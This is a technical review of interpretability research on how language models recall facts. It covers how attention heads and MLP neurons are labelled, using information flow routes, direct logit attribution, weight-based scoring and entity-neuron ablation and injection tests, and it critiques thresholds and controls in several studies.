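Longer sentences change the first of these labels. In sentences of *N* tokens, a head that is active for every answer and nothing else has a general score of 1/*N*, which exceeds 0.1 only if *N* is below ten. The template for films, which ends "was directed by the director with the name of", comes to 13 tokens even if the title and the director's name are one token each. If all ten relations had templates of that length, the head's general score would be 0.077 and it would be labelled an entity head.

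The real templates range from 7 to 13 tokens, if each word and punctuation mark is one token. With one-token subjects and answers, the head's general score averages 0.112 over the 160 facts, so the head is still labelled general. With two-token subjects the score falls to 0.100, just above the threshold. With three-token subjects it falls to 0.091, and the head is labelled an entity head, although its part in recalling the answers has not changed. Longer answers raise the score because the head is then active for more of the sentence. Many subjects in the dataset, such as Rio de Janeiro and *The Hunger Games*, have at least three tokens, so the label of such a head could depend on how the tokeniser splits names.

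The wording of the templates can also create specialised labels. Eight of the ten templates end in "of", and the other two, for official languages and chief executives, end in "is". A head that takes part when, and only when, the model predicts the word after "is" would be active for all 31 facts in these two relations. This gives it an entity score of 0.097, just under the threshold. Its activity after "is" in other templates, such as "is part of the country of", brings its general score to only about 0.07. The head would therefore be labelled a relation-answer head for two relations, even though it responds to a common verb.

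Ferrando and Voita computed the importance of every head and MLP layer in Llama 2-7B on 1,000 sentences of web text. When they plotted the resulting patterns, coloured by part of speech, the patterns clustered more clearly by the current token than by the next one. For function words, the patterns indicated the current token's part of speech fairly accurately. They also differed sharply between the first piece of a word and later pieces. A head's activity when the model predicts an answer may therefore depend as much on the "of" or "is" before the answer as on the fact.

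### How much evidence each label needs

The fact-answer label needs the least evidence. If an answer has one token, the fact-answer score is either 0 or 1, so the threshold has no effect and a single appearance is enough. Suppose a head enters the route for any given answer by chance 1% of the time. Over 160 facts, it has an 80% chance of appearing at least once. This includes a 71% chance of being labelled a fact-answer head and a 9% chance of being labelled a relation-answer head because two of its appearances fall in the same relation.

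It is unknown how many of the 99 fact-answer heads are of this kind, but the role was also the least stable across checkpoints, as one would expect if chance played a part. A second template for each fact would help. If a head had to appear for the same fact in both wordings, and its appearances were independent, the 80% would fall below 2%.

Hakimi and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed threshold could bias the results. They chose 0.1 after examining the distribution of component contributions, and they report that other values within a reasonable range leave the overall trends unchanged. This is a fair defence of the paper's main claims, which are about trends such as the growing number of active heads. It is much less useful for judging the label of a particular head, since many heads can swap labels while the overall trend stays the same. In the table above, raising θ from 0.10 to 0.11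 would turn the entity head into a relation-answer head, and raising it to 0.15 would turn the general head into an entity head.

Their warning that the high threshold may exaggerate how general the MLP layers look is harder to follow. The general set contains every component that scores above θ, so raising θ cannot add layers to it. With θ at 0.1, even more of the layers would probably have been general. Their other caveat, that a whole layer looks general because it pools thousands of neurons, is more convincing.

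Publishing the scores along with the labels would let readers distinguish a head with a general score of 0.14 and a score of 1 at answers from one that is active everywhere. They could also apply a different threshold without tracing the routes again.

### What the routes can and can't support

Using routes was practical for Hakimi and colleagues because the method needs only one ordinary run of the model per text and no carefully matched pairs of prompts. Ferrando and Voita found their method about 100 times faster than an automated patching method on a batch of 50 examples, taking 5 seconds instead of 8 minutes. The full analysis of OLMo-7B, with all its checkpoints, took about 24 hours on eight GPUs. Hakimi and colleagues judged that patching at that scale would take too much compute, so they couldn't compare the two methods on their own data.

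The method also avoids self-repair, since it removes nothing. The price is that a route can't show whether the model needed the head.

Hakimi and colleagues note that routes may also miss finer interactions between components. They couldn't extend the analysis to the Pythia models, which have many public checkpoints, because those models compute attention and MLP outputs in parallel. The importance formula needs only a sum of vectors, so this limit seems to come from how Ferrando and Voita set up the graph rather than from the basic idea.

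An independent test found mixed results on how well routes identify the parts of a model that matter. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared a range of methods for finding circuits. Each method ranked the connections in a model. The researchers kept the top-ranked connections, at ten sizes from 0.1% of the model to all of it, and replaced everything else with activations from a contrasting prompt. They measured how far the circuit's faithfulness was from 1 across these sizes, so a score of 0 is perfect.

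| Task and model | Information flow routes | Random ranking | Estimated patching effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Choosing the right name, GPT-2 small | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Choosing the right name, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Harder science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.22 |

The method in the last column uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection. It beat information flow routes, which Mueller and colleagues describe as non-causal, in all 11 combinations of task and model. Information flow routes did better than a random ranking in eight of the 11 and worse in three.

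This result has two caveats. None of the tasks is recall of simple facts like Canada's capital, although the science questions need some knowledge. The test also relies on patching, so it doesn't count heads that do the same work on both prompts. A method that ranks such heads highly uses up the circuit's budget on them without improving its score.

### Subtracting a contrasting prompt

Ferrando and Voita had found these shared heads too. They traced routes in GPT-2 small for sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and end with "John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Researchers had already found a circuit for this task by patching. The routes contained most of that circuit's heads, plus several others that were active in nearly every sentence.

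They then traced routes for contrasting sentences with three different names, which remove the task because no name is repeated. For each head, they subtracted its frequency on these sentences from its frequency on the originals. This removed the heads that were active almost everywhere and left those specific to the task. Heads that attend to the previous token were important in both kinds of sentence, so they are not specific to the task either, even though they belong to the circuit found by patching. The result depends on the choice of contrasting sentences, as it does in patching.

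Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same but Different*, ran into the same issue when they used routes to compare languages. They traced 50 English and 50 Chinese examples of the name task in BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model, and recorded how often each head was active. The correlation between the two languages was 0.72. As a control, they compared the English name task with an unrelated English task, putting verbs into the past tense. The correlation was still 0.48, which suggests that the shared task doesn't account for all of the 0.72. Many of the heads active in both English tasks were also active in the Chinese task. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these heads are generic, though they didn't test this, and they note that routes tend to produce "more generic components and larger circuits" than patching does.

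The set subtraction in the four-role scheme removes a head from the narrower roles once it passes a broader threshold, no matter how much more active the head is on one relation than on the rest. Suppose one head is active for 30% of tokens in general and for every capital, while a second is active for two of the 19 capitals and nothing else. The four-role scheme labels the first a general head and the second a relation-answer head. Subtracting each head's usual frequency from its frequency on capitals would instead give a difference of 70 percentage points for the first head and about 11 for the second.

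## Labelling attention heads by what they read and what they write

Heads that are active on the same prompts can contribute different things. When a prompt asks for Canada's capital, a head that is active for every capital might write "Ottawa", write the names of many cities, or just carry "Canada" to the last position for an MLP layer to use. Researchers tell these cases apart by checking which tokens the head reads from and which tokens its output favours.

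### Direct logit attribution, token by token

Direct logit attribution measures how much a head's output adds to the logit of a chosen token. If *a* is the head's output at the last position, *u* is the stored vector for the token and *s* is the factor by which the final normalisation step divides the stream, then

contribution to the token = (*u* · *a*) / *s*

*s* comes from the full run of the model, so the contributions of all components still add up to the logit, apart from some constant terms. The same output contributes less to the logit on a prompt where *s* is larger.

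Researchers subtract a head's average contribution over the whole vocabulary to remove whatever it adds equally to all tokens. A head that adds 1.5 to "Ottawa" and 0.2 to the average token has a centred contribution of 1.3 to "Ottawa".

Since a head's output is a sum over positions, Chughtai and colleagues could also divide the contribution among the tokens of the prompt:

contribution from position *j* = *A*ⱼ × (*u* · *Wx*ⱼ) / *s*

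Here *A*ⱼ is the head's attention weight on position *j*, *x*ⱼ is the normalised stream at that position, and *W* is the head's fixed matrix. The division is exact. In the invented example below, a head reads from "Canada has the capital city of" and the chosen token is "Ottawa".

| Source token | Attention weight | Score for "Ottawa" in the copied vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.20 |
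| capital | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| city | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| has, the, of | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The subject supplies 1.20 of the total and the relation supplies 0.10. Chughtai and colleagues average these two amounts over all the prompts for a relation and compare the averages. They label a head a subject head if the subject's average is more than ten times the relation's, a relation head if the relation's average is more than ten times the subject's, and mixed otherwise.

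Suppose the two amounts are 0.90 and 0.05 for France, and 0.60 and 0.09 for Egypt. The averages over the three countries are 0.90 and 0.08. Their ratio is 11.25, so this is a subject head for capitals. On the Egypt prompt alone, the ratio would be 6.7. If the relation had supplied 0.15 for Egypt instead of 0.09, the overall ratio would drop to 9 and the head would be mixed.

Chughtai and colleagues call the boundaries somewhat arbitrary. The rule also handles negative contributions oddly. If the relation's average were −0.01, the ratio would be −90, which is not above ten, so a head that reads almost entirely from the subject would count as mixed. Since the ratio doesn't depend on the size of the contributions, the rule only makes sense for heads that contribute a fair amount. Chughtai and colleagues applied it mainly to the ten heads with the largest contributions.

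### What the three kinds of head write

The rule uses only the correct answer, so it can't show what else a head promotes. To find this out, Chughtai and colleagues used their sets of other attributes and other answers. In Pythia-2.8b, 37% of the top ten heads over all prompts were subject heads, 33% were relation heads and 30% were mixed. The split varied by relation. For sports, seven of the top ten were mixed and only one was a relation head.

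Subject heads extract mostly the same attributes whatever the question, so they promote "basketball" even when the prompt asks for Michael Jordan's country. Some heads cover a wider range of attributes than others. Head 2 in layer 17 (L17H2) promotes "USA" and "Chicago" for Jordan, and "Italy" and "Rome" for the Colosseum. L21H9 produces the right sport for several athletes but "fight" for the Colosseum, so "sport head" would be too narrow a label.

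The output of relation heads hardly depends on the subject, and they can promote a wider range of answers than the relation calls for. On "England has the capital city of", the most important relation head ranks "city", "metropolitan" and "urban" above "London", and its top 50 tokens include Chicago and Philadelphia as well as Paris and Dublin. It looks more like a head for cities than for capitals. Another relation head, L13H31, is important for both sports and countries. On a broader set of 10,000 prompts, its top tokens were mostly words for places and positions.

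From the subject tokens, mixed heads extract the correct answer more than competing answers, and from the relation tokens they extract many answers of the right type. For example, L23H22 extracts "Italy" mostly from "Colosseum" and partly from "is in the country of".

The MLP layers at the last position behave rather like relation heads. On the England prompt, the top two tokens in their combined output are Budapest and Oslo, and London isn't in the top 50.

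### How the contributions add up

Chughtai and colleagues call this kind of recall additive because the contributions add up on the right answer. An example with invented logits shows how much this can matter.

| | Ottawa | Toronto | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation head | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

If these were the only three tokens, the subject head alone would give Ottawa and Toronto a probability of 47% each. The two heads together would give Ottawa 79%, although neither head alone ranks it above both other tokens.

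The architecture guarantees that the contributions sum to the logit. Chughtai and colleagues found that no single type of component supplied most of the support for the correct answer. Measured by the answer's centred logit, subject heads supplied 18% of that support, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. These are not shares of the final logit, because the paper left out several components that lower the answer's logit.

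They also removed each group's direct contribution to the logits while leaving its effect on later components in place, which avoids self-repair. For capitals, the model's loss was originally 1.41, a typical probability of about 24% for the right answer. Removing the subject heads' contribution raised the loss by 67%. Removing the relation heads' contribution raised it by 206%, which lowered the typical probability to about 1%. The relation heads have such a large effect because the model is less likely to name a city at all without them.

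The balance was very different for the question of which nutrient a food mainly contains. Removing the relation heads raised the loss by only 11%, while removing the subject heads raised it by 190%. So the 18% and 24% shares average over relations that work quite differently.

### Do relation heads really ignore the subject?

A relation head reads from words like "capital city", but information about the subject, such as Canada, might already have reached those words. To check, Chughtai and colleagues took the outputs of the top five relation heads on one prompt and inserted them into another prompt with the same relation and a different subject. If the outputs carried subject information, the model should have got worse at naming the right answer.

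Average performance did not fall for sports. For countries, the log probability of the right answer did not fall either, but its lead over the other subject's answer shrank slightly. Chughtai and colleagues report invariance only "for some relationships", so the claim that relation heads ignore the subject is best treated as a good approximation in this model.

It is a worse approximation in Pythia-6.9b, where L26H6 attends only to the relation tokens yet promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. Chughtai and colleagues suspected that an earlier head had copied facts about the athlete to the word "sport". When they stopped the relation tokens from attending to the subject, L26H6 promoted the same set of sports for every athlete, which supports their explanation.

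Splitting by source token shows which position a head read from, but the information there may have come from somewhere else. Mixed heads in the smaller model have the same problem. Chughtai and colleagues blocked the earlier relation tokens from attending to the subject in 18 combinations of head and prompt. The correct answer's rank among the tokens that the head drew from the relation then fell in 11 cases and rose in three. For head L23H22 and the Colosseum prompt, "Italy" fell from first to sixteenth.

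Later work has revised the account of subject heads more. Chughtai and colleagues found only a few heads whose attention to the subject depended on the question in an interpretable way. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, found a much stronger dependence in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used prompts about facts that change over time, such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer is Real Madrid but would be Juventus for 2020. At every layer of every model, changing the relation altered which heads read from the subject far more than changing the year did.

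They then chose the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject was most sensitive to the relation, and removed only what these heads carried from the last subject token to the end of the prompt. This changed the model's top answer in 52% to 67% of prompts about facts they had not used to choose the heads. Removing the same kind of contribution from random heads, matched for size, changed the top answer in 8% to 12% of prompts, and removing it from heads chosen for their sensitivity to the year changed it in 2% to 5%.

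The two studies don't strictly conflict, because a head can extract the same attribute every time but weight it differently. Niwa and colleagues also didn't sort the heads by what they write. Still, it now seems unlikely that subject heads in these models work mostly without regard to the question.

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* offers some support for studying heads one at a time. It trained simple classifiers to distinguish five relations, using five examples of each. The classifiers were right about 90% of the time in all four models tested when they used the separate outputs of individual heads at the position before the answer, and 75% to 87% of the time when they used the summed attention output. Accuracy fell to about 65% when they could use only what each head had read from the subject's last token, as one would expect if much of the information about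 the relation comes from other words. However, separate outputs also give a classifier many more numbers to use, and a classifier's success doesn't show that the model uses the same information.

### Heads that pass on the country

All of these labels depend on which token the researcher scores. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, scored the country as well as the capital and reached a different account. They gave GPT-2 small 225 prompts, made from 15 countries and 15 templates such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". They found by patching that L9H8 and L10H0 had the largest positive effects on the correct capital.

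L9H8 and L10H0 both attend mainly to the country. Lv and colleagues found that, across prompts, each head's attention to the country correlated with the dot product of its output and the country's stored vector (0.77 for L9H8 and 0.90 for L10H0). So the more a head attends to "France", the more strongly it writes "France" at the last position. They conclude that the heads pass the country as an argument to a later step that works like a function for looking up capitals.

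The correlations are good evidence that the heads copy the country's name. They are weaker evidence for the rest of the account, because a head's output tends to grow with its attention weight anyway, and the correlations don't show what later layers do with the name. L9H8 also does more than copy the name. When Lv and colleagues applied its matrix to the vector at the country, correct capitals appeared among the top five tokens, so it might be an argument-passing head when scored on "France" and a subject head when scored on "Paris". L10H0 can't map countries to capitals this way, and it is active on many unrelated tasks.

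Lv and colleagues locate most of the lookup in the MLP layer after L10H0, because the capital first becomes more probable than the country there. But that layer's output, decoded on its own, gives both a probability of zero, so they approximate it as a weighted sum of the layer's inputs plus a constant vector. Within the plane defined by the stored vectors for the country and the capital, the constant vector points from the country towards the capital, with a cosine similarity of 0.946. A random direction in the plane would come at least this close about one time in ten. The cosine similarity in GPT-2 large is 0.821, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

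Niwa and colleagues provide better evidence for this division of labour, using years instead of countries. They took the part of the attention output that came from the year, computed how it differed between 2010 and 2020, and added the difference to the other year's run. This recovered 37% to 49% of the shift between the two answers. Adding the same difference while holding the MLP outputs at the last position fixed recovered at most 1%. The heads were carrying something like the year itself, and the MLP layers turned it into a preference for one club.

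Direct logit attribution would give those heads almost no credit, because what they write barely affects the answer until an MLP layer has processed it. For the simple facts in Chughtai and colleagues' dataset, MLP layers at the last position raised many answers without favouring the right one, but here the upper MLP layers do help choose between the candidates.

The additive account holds reasonably well in this setting. Information about the year can also reach the answer through the subject, because "Ronaldo" comes after "2010" and can attend to it. Niwa and colleagues let each model use one path at a time, then both together. The separate gains in the correct answer's lead summed to within 5% of the joint gain in three models and fell 7% short in the fourth. The path through the subject supplied 64% to 75% of the gain for questions about political and other offices, but 20% to 46% for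 sports teams.

### Heads that favour memory or the prompt

Some labels describe a head's role when the prompt contradicts what the model has learned. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) used prompts that, for example, give London as the capital of Poland and then ask for the capital of Poland. For each head, they calculated the difference between its contributions to "Warsaw" and "London". They called heads that contribute more to "Warsaw" memory heads and those that contribute more to "London" in-context heads.

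Yu and colleagues computed this difference for all 384 heads of Pythia-1.4b on 200 prompts. The heads varied from batch to batch, but a few pushed consistently in one direction. From these, they chose the memory head and the in-context head that changed the most answers when their outputs were scaled. Multiplying the memory head's value vectors by −0.7 made the model give the false capital on 88% of nearly 63,000 prompts and the true one on 4%. Making the model prefer the true capital was harder. They also warn that the memory head may have other roles and that the mechanism may not generalise well.

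*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) extended the labels to larger groups of heads. It used gradients to estimate each head's importance for the memorised answer and for the answer given in the context, then labelled the top 5% for each as memory heads and context heads. Selecting a fixed percentage always produces heads of both kinds, so the labels need support from a further test. In this case, the two groups did differ clearly in which answer they extracted at the last position.

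The same head can lower the probability of a false answer in one prompt and raise it in another, which is evidence against assigning each head to one side. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) removed heads from Gemma-2b one at a time, using prompts that made a false claim about a capital in either a single sentence or a coherent paragraph supporting it. They picked the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the false answer in the single-sentence prompts. For two of the four, removal lowered that probability in the paragraph prompts. Removing L9H3, for example, raised it by 0.13 with the single sentence and lowered it by 0.17 with the paragraph.

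Li and colleagues also found that the effects of removing several heads are not additive. With the paragraphs, the original model gave the true capital a probability of 0.03. Removing the head whose removal helped most raised this to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it to only 0.14. The heads' direct contributions could still be additive, because later heads respond to the changed stream and then contribute something different.

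The labels hold up better when the prompts change less. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) retested heads in GPT-2 that promote the factual answer. They still promoted it when the opening premise changed, although their strength varied somewhat. When the sentence structure changed, increasing the heads' attention could still produce more factual answers, but the effect was weaker.

Wording also affects which answer a model gives. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated Yu and colleagues' behavioural experiments on 31 models but did not retest the head labels. Larger models tended to favour the memorised answer, as in the original study, but rephrasing the question alone changed how often a model gave that answer by up to 95 percentage points. A head label based on one template may therefore depend on a balance between memory and context that another template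 would reverse.

Even saying that a head favours certain tokens can be too simple. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studied questions with several correct answers, where the model must give a new answer each time without repeating earlier ones. Most heads promoted some tokens and suppressed others, so separate labels for recall heads and suppression heads would have fitted few of them.

### Reading labels from the weights

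All the procedures so far depend on the prompts the researcher chooses. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, avoid this by labelling heads without running the model. Their method, MAPS, gives each head a score for every pair of tokens:

score for Canada → Ottawa = *u* · *We*

Here *e* is the token vector for "Canada", *W* is the head's fixed matrix and *u* is the stored vector for "Ottawa". This formula is almost the same as the one for splitting a contribution by source token, but it omits the attention weight and uses the original token vector instead of the stream enriched by earlier layers. The score therefore estimates what the head would write if it attended to "Canada", but doesn't show whether it ever does.

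To find heads that map countries to their capitals, Elhelo and Geva take a list of countries with their capitals and count how often the right capital is among a head's top tokens for the country. They use the top ten tokens for most models and the top 25 for Llama 3.1, which has a larger vocabulary. A head gets the label if it succeeds on at least 15% of the pairs, so a "country-to-capital head" may fail on most countries. They chose the 15% threshold partly by comparison with randomly initialised heads.

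They checked the scores against what the heads write on prompts like "This is a document about England". In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation across heads was 0.85 for capitals but only about 0.45 for works and their locations. This may be because the token for a work carries little information about its location until the early layers have enriched it.

Elhelo and Geva also removed the highest-scoring heads for a relation, up to 150 of them in Pythia 12B. For capitals, this reduced accuracy from 97% to zero but left accuracy on control tasks unchanged at about 90%. Removing the same number of random heads left accuracy on capitals at 95%. This is strong evidence that the highest-scoring heads matter for capitals as a group, but much weaker evidence for any one label, because the group can include heads that score well below the threshold.

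This search could easily miss a relation head. If the head reads "capital" and writes the names of many capitals, it may score poorly on pairs like "Canada" and "Ottawa", and the researcher would have to test pairs like "capital" and "Ottawa" instead. MAPS also finds few labels in early layers, and it can't describe operations that depend on position or on phrases longer than a token.

The main advantage of MAPS is that it can find abilities that a particular set of prompts doesn't reveal. In GPT-2 small, it recovered the name-copying heads that earlier researchers had found by patching, along with 25 heads performing similar operations that were missing from those analyses. It also found further functions for all the heads that already had labels. Elhelo and Geva grouped their 20 relations into four categories: knowledge, language, translation and simple algorithms. Between 11% and 38% of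 the labelled heads, depending on the model, had labels from more than one category. If such a head were tested only on capitals, its label would describe just one of its functions.

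## Finding MLP neurons that respond to one entity or one relation

A model with 7 billion parameters has roughly a thousand attention heads but several hundred thousand MLP neurons, which is too many to check by hand. Researchers therefore score all the neurons automatically and study the highest-scoring ones. Two recent studies worked this way, one looking for neurons that respond to a single entity, such as Canada, whatever the prompt asks about it, and the other for neurons that respond to a single relation, such as a company's chief executive, whatever the company.

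### Scoring neurons for one entity

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for MLP neurons that respond to one entity. They call these "entity cells", after the grandmother cell, a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. They searched mainly in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers and about 530,000 MLP neurons. Entity cells are different from the entity role in Hakimi and colleagues' scheme.

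For Canada, the procedure has four steps:

1. Write prompts such as "The origin of Canada" and "The location of Canada", and record every neuron's activation at the last token of the name.
2. Standardise each activation. Subtract the neuron's mean over 399 generic prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in", and divide by its standard deviation over the same prompts. Call the result *z*.
3. Give each neuron a score, using its *z* values on the Canada prompts: score = (mean of *z*)² / standard deviation of *z*.
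4. Take the neuron with the highest score in the whole network.

The two neurons below are invented.

| | Baseline mean and standard deviation | Activations on four Canada prompts | *z* | Mean of *z* | Standard deviation of *z* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0.1 and 0.2 | 1.7, 1.9, 1.7, 1.9 | 8, 9, 8, 9 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 144.5 |
| Neuron B | 0.5 and 1.0 | 4.5, 16.5, 6.5, 14.5 | 4, 16, 6, 14 | 10 | 5.1 | 19.6 |

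Neuron B is more active on average, even after standardising, but neuron A ranks higher because its activity barely depends on the rest of the prompt. For example, neuron B might respond strongly to Canada only when the prompt is about geography. Squaring the mean discards its sign, so a neuron whose activation at "Canada" is always far below its baseline can also rank highly.

The score does not compare Canada with other entities. Its baseline comes from the last token of each generic prompt, which may be a word like "in", so a neuron that responds to any name could also score well. The results make this less of a concern. Such a neuron would have ranked first for many entities, but Yona and colleagues ran the procedure on 200 popular entities from PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, and their table lists 197 different neurons.

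The small number of prompts is a bigger problem. The paper lists 100 attributes for the template, but the stated setting for finding the neurons is two prompts per entity. With only two values, the standard deviation can be tiny by chance. Suppose neuron C has *z* values of 1.00 and 1.01. Its score is 202, higher than neuron A's, although it is only about one standard deviation above its baseline. Two more prompts, with *z* values of 0.2 and 1.8, would lower its score to 1.8.

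Neurons that ranked first by chance should be spread across the network, but for 99% of the entities, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5, which hold 21% of the neurons. The two exceptions were the titles "Power" and "Saw", whose top neurons were in layers 22 and 27. Yona and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign that the model identifies early which entity a name refers to, and they point out that the ranking included every layer. But the score probably favours early layers. Little information from earlier words has reached the residual stream at "Canada" by then, so their neurons' activations should differ less between "The origin of Canada" and "The location of Canada", and a smaller standard deviation gives a higher score.

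### Reversing and injecting a neuron

A high score only shows that a neuron is consistently active. To test whether recall depends on the neuron, Yona and colleagues multiplied its activation by factors from 1 down to −3. They scaled recall so that the intact model scores 1 and unfamiliar names set the low reference point. When they multiplied the activation of the top neuron for Barack Obama (layer 2, neuron 10941) by −3, recall about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996.

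Across all 200 entities, 131 neurons passed an automated version of this check, which required a substantial loss for the entity without a general breakdown of the model. The neurons for Canada, Paris and Texas passed, but those for some other well-known entities, including China, Berlin and George Washington, failed.

Yona and colleagues treat these results as evidence that the neurons are necessary for recall. But multiplying a neuron's activation by −3 does more than remove its output, because it also adds three times that output in the opposite direction. Suppose the stream at "Obama" contains 5 units of some signal that identifies him, and the neuron supplies 1 of them. Removing the neuron would leave 4 units, but multiplying its activation by −3 would leave only 1. The intervention can therefore remove most of the signal even when the neuron supplies only a fifth of it. Setting the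 activation to zero is a more direct test of whether the model needs the neuron.

In the second test, they checked whether activating the neuron is enough for the model to recall the facts. They replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the residual stream at "X" to an average over entities. Then they set the Obama neuron to a value based on its activation for Obama. They counted an answer as recovered if its first token was among the model's five most likely. They ran this test on the 131 entities that had passed the first test, with two questions each, and reported results for the 109 questions that the model answered correctly when given the real name.

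Injecting the right neuron recovered 63.3% of these answers. The average alone recovered 1.8%, as did injecting another entity's neuron. Allowing up to five neurons instead of one increased the number of entities that met the criterion for success only from 41 to 42 out of 79.

The 63.3% is probably inflated, because Yona and colleagues tried nine injection strengths and kept the best one for each entity. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since nine independent tries with a 1.8% chance of success would produce at least one success only about 15% of the time. A more serious limitation is that the strengths ranged from 1 to 200 times the difference between the neuron's value for the entity and its average value. If a neuron works only at 200 times that difference, the test shows what its output vector can do but not what the neuron contributes in ordinary recall.

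Scoring only the first token may also inflate the results. A neuron that promotes words connected with France would recover several answers about Paris without retrieving any particular fact, and Yona and colleagues acknowledge that their scores could reflect this kind of priming. They chose popular entities and report that the method works for fewer of the less popular ones.

### A name or an entity

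The full table of neurons allows a check on what "entity-selective" means here. Four pairs of names in it end in the same word.

| Names | Top neuron | Passed the ablation check |
|---|---|---|
| Madrid, Atlético de Madrid | the same (layer 2, 10473) | both |
| Japan, Empire of Japan | the same (layer 1, 7726) | both |
| Troy, Helen of Troy | the same (layer 2, 17460) | Troy only |
| Mexico, New Mexico | different (layer 1, 977, and layer 4, 10866) | New Mexico only |

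In each pair of names, the neuron seems to respond to the last word, even when the names refer to different things. Japan and the Empire of Japan are arguably one country at different times, but Madrid is a city, Atlético de Madrid is a football club, and Helen is a person.

Yona and colleagues argue that the neurons respond to the entity itself, because the same neuron ranks first when the name is written differently. Neuron 10941 ranked first for most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama". The acronym "FBI" and the bureau's full name shared a top neuron, and so did "Paris" written in several languages and scripts. This is good evidence that the neurons don't just detect one string of tokens, since "FBI" and "Investigation" have nothing in common as strings.

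Alias tests don't settle whether a neuron responds to an entity or to its name, because they change the word and keep the entity, while the pairs in the table keep the word and change the entity. A neuron that responds to the name "Madrid" in any spelling or language would pass every alias test and still be active for the football club, so "the name Madrid" would be a better label for it than "Madrid, the city".

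The ablation check also can't distinguish a neuron that detects an entity from one that detects a word in its name. If a neuron detects the word "Up", reversing it will still damage recall about the film, because the question contains the word. Many of the 200 entities are titles made of ordinary words, such as *Cars*, *Up* and *Lost*, and a prompt like "The purpose of Up" contains little to indicate the film. Yet the neurons for all three passed. In the table's catch-all category, which consists mostly of titles, 45 of 64 neurons passed (70%), compared with 26 of 48 for people (54%).

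Mexico and New Mexico, the pair that doesn't share a neuron, show that the last word of a name doesn't always determine its neuron. New Mexico's neuron is three layers later, which would give the model more layers in which to combine "New" with "Mexico", though one pair is too little to establish this. To claim that a neuron responds to an entity, researchers should test it on other entities that share part of the name. For the Obama neuron, Michelle Obama would be a much stricter control than Donald Trump.

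### Weaker results in other models

Yona and colleagues repeated the procedure on six more models. Further training to follow instructions changed little. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had the same top neuron as the base model for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 neurons passed the ablation check. In Qwen3-8B, the top neurons were again in early layers, but intervening on them had weaker effects. The results were weaker still in other model families. The results in the injection column below use up to five neurons per entity.

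| Model | Passed the ablation check (of 200) | Of these, also passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In the last four models, the top neuron stayed the same only 30% to 50% of the time when the form of the name changed. OLMo-7B looks best of the four on injection, but reversing the target's neuron also reduced recall about the control entity. The procedure always returns a top neuron, so a researcher who stopped at the ranking would have 200 "entity neurons" in Llama 3.1 8B, only five of which pass both tests.

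An earlier investigation of Pythia-2.8b by Google DeepMind's interpretability team is also evidence against the idea that every model has a single point of access to an entity. The team found nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan. They replaced each neuron in layers 2 to 6 with its average activation at "Jordan", one neuron at a time, and measured the effect on each fact. If the same neurons gave access to everything about Jordan, a neuron that mattered for one fact should have mattered for the others. The correlations between facts were very low, except for a moderate one between the year he entered the NBA draft and the year he played in the Olympics.

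A neuron with a large effect on all nine facts would have raised all these correlations, so Pythia-2.8b probably has no such neuron for Jordan in those layers. However, the test used a weaker intervention than Yona and colleagues' reversal, and self-repair could have hidden some effects.

In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Arora and colleagues found groups of broader neurons instead. In their circuit for answering what the capital of the state containing Dallas is, the group they labelled "Dallas" has two neurons. One is automatically described as "primarily Houston" and the other as "various Texas locations". Scaling the group's activations changed the model's top answer, so the neurons matter for this prompt, but neither description is specific to Dallas. The model may identify the city by combining several neurons that each respond to more than one place. This would help explain why single neurons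 do so badly in the injection test on a closely related model.

### Scoring neurons for one relation

Liu and colleagues searched for relation-specific neurons in the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2. They scored each neuron by how well its activation separates one relation's prompts from prompts about other relations. First, they averaged the neuron's activation over all the tokens in a prompt, which gives one number per prompt. Then they computed its average precision:

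1. Sort the prompts by this number, highest first.
2. At each prompt that belongs to the relation, calculate what share of the prompts so far belong to it.
3. Average these shares.

Suppose two of ten prompts ask for a chief executive. If they rank first and second for a neuron, it scores 1, the maximum. If they rank first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, which average to a score of 0.75. When there are four other prompts for each prompt about the relation, a neuron unrelated to it would score about 0.2.

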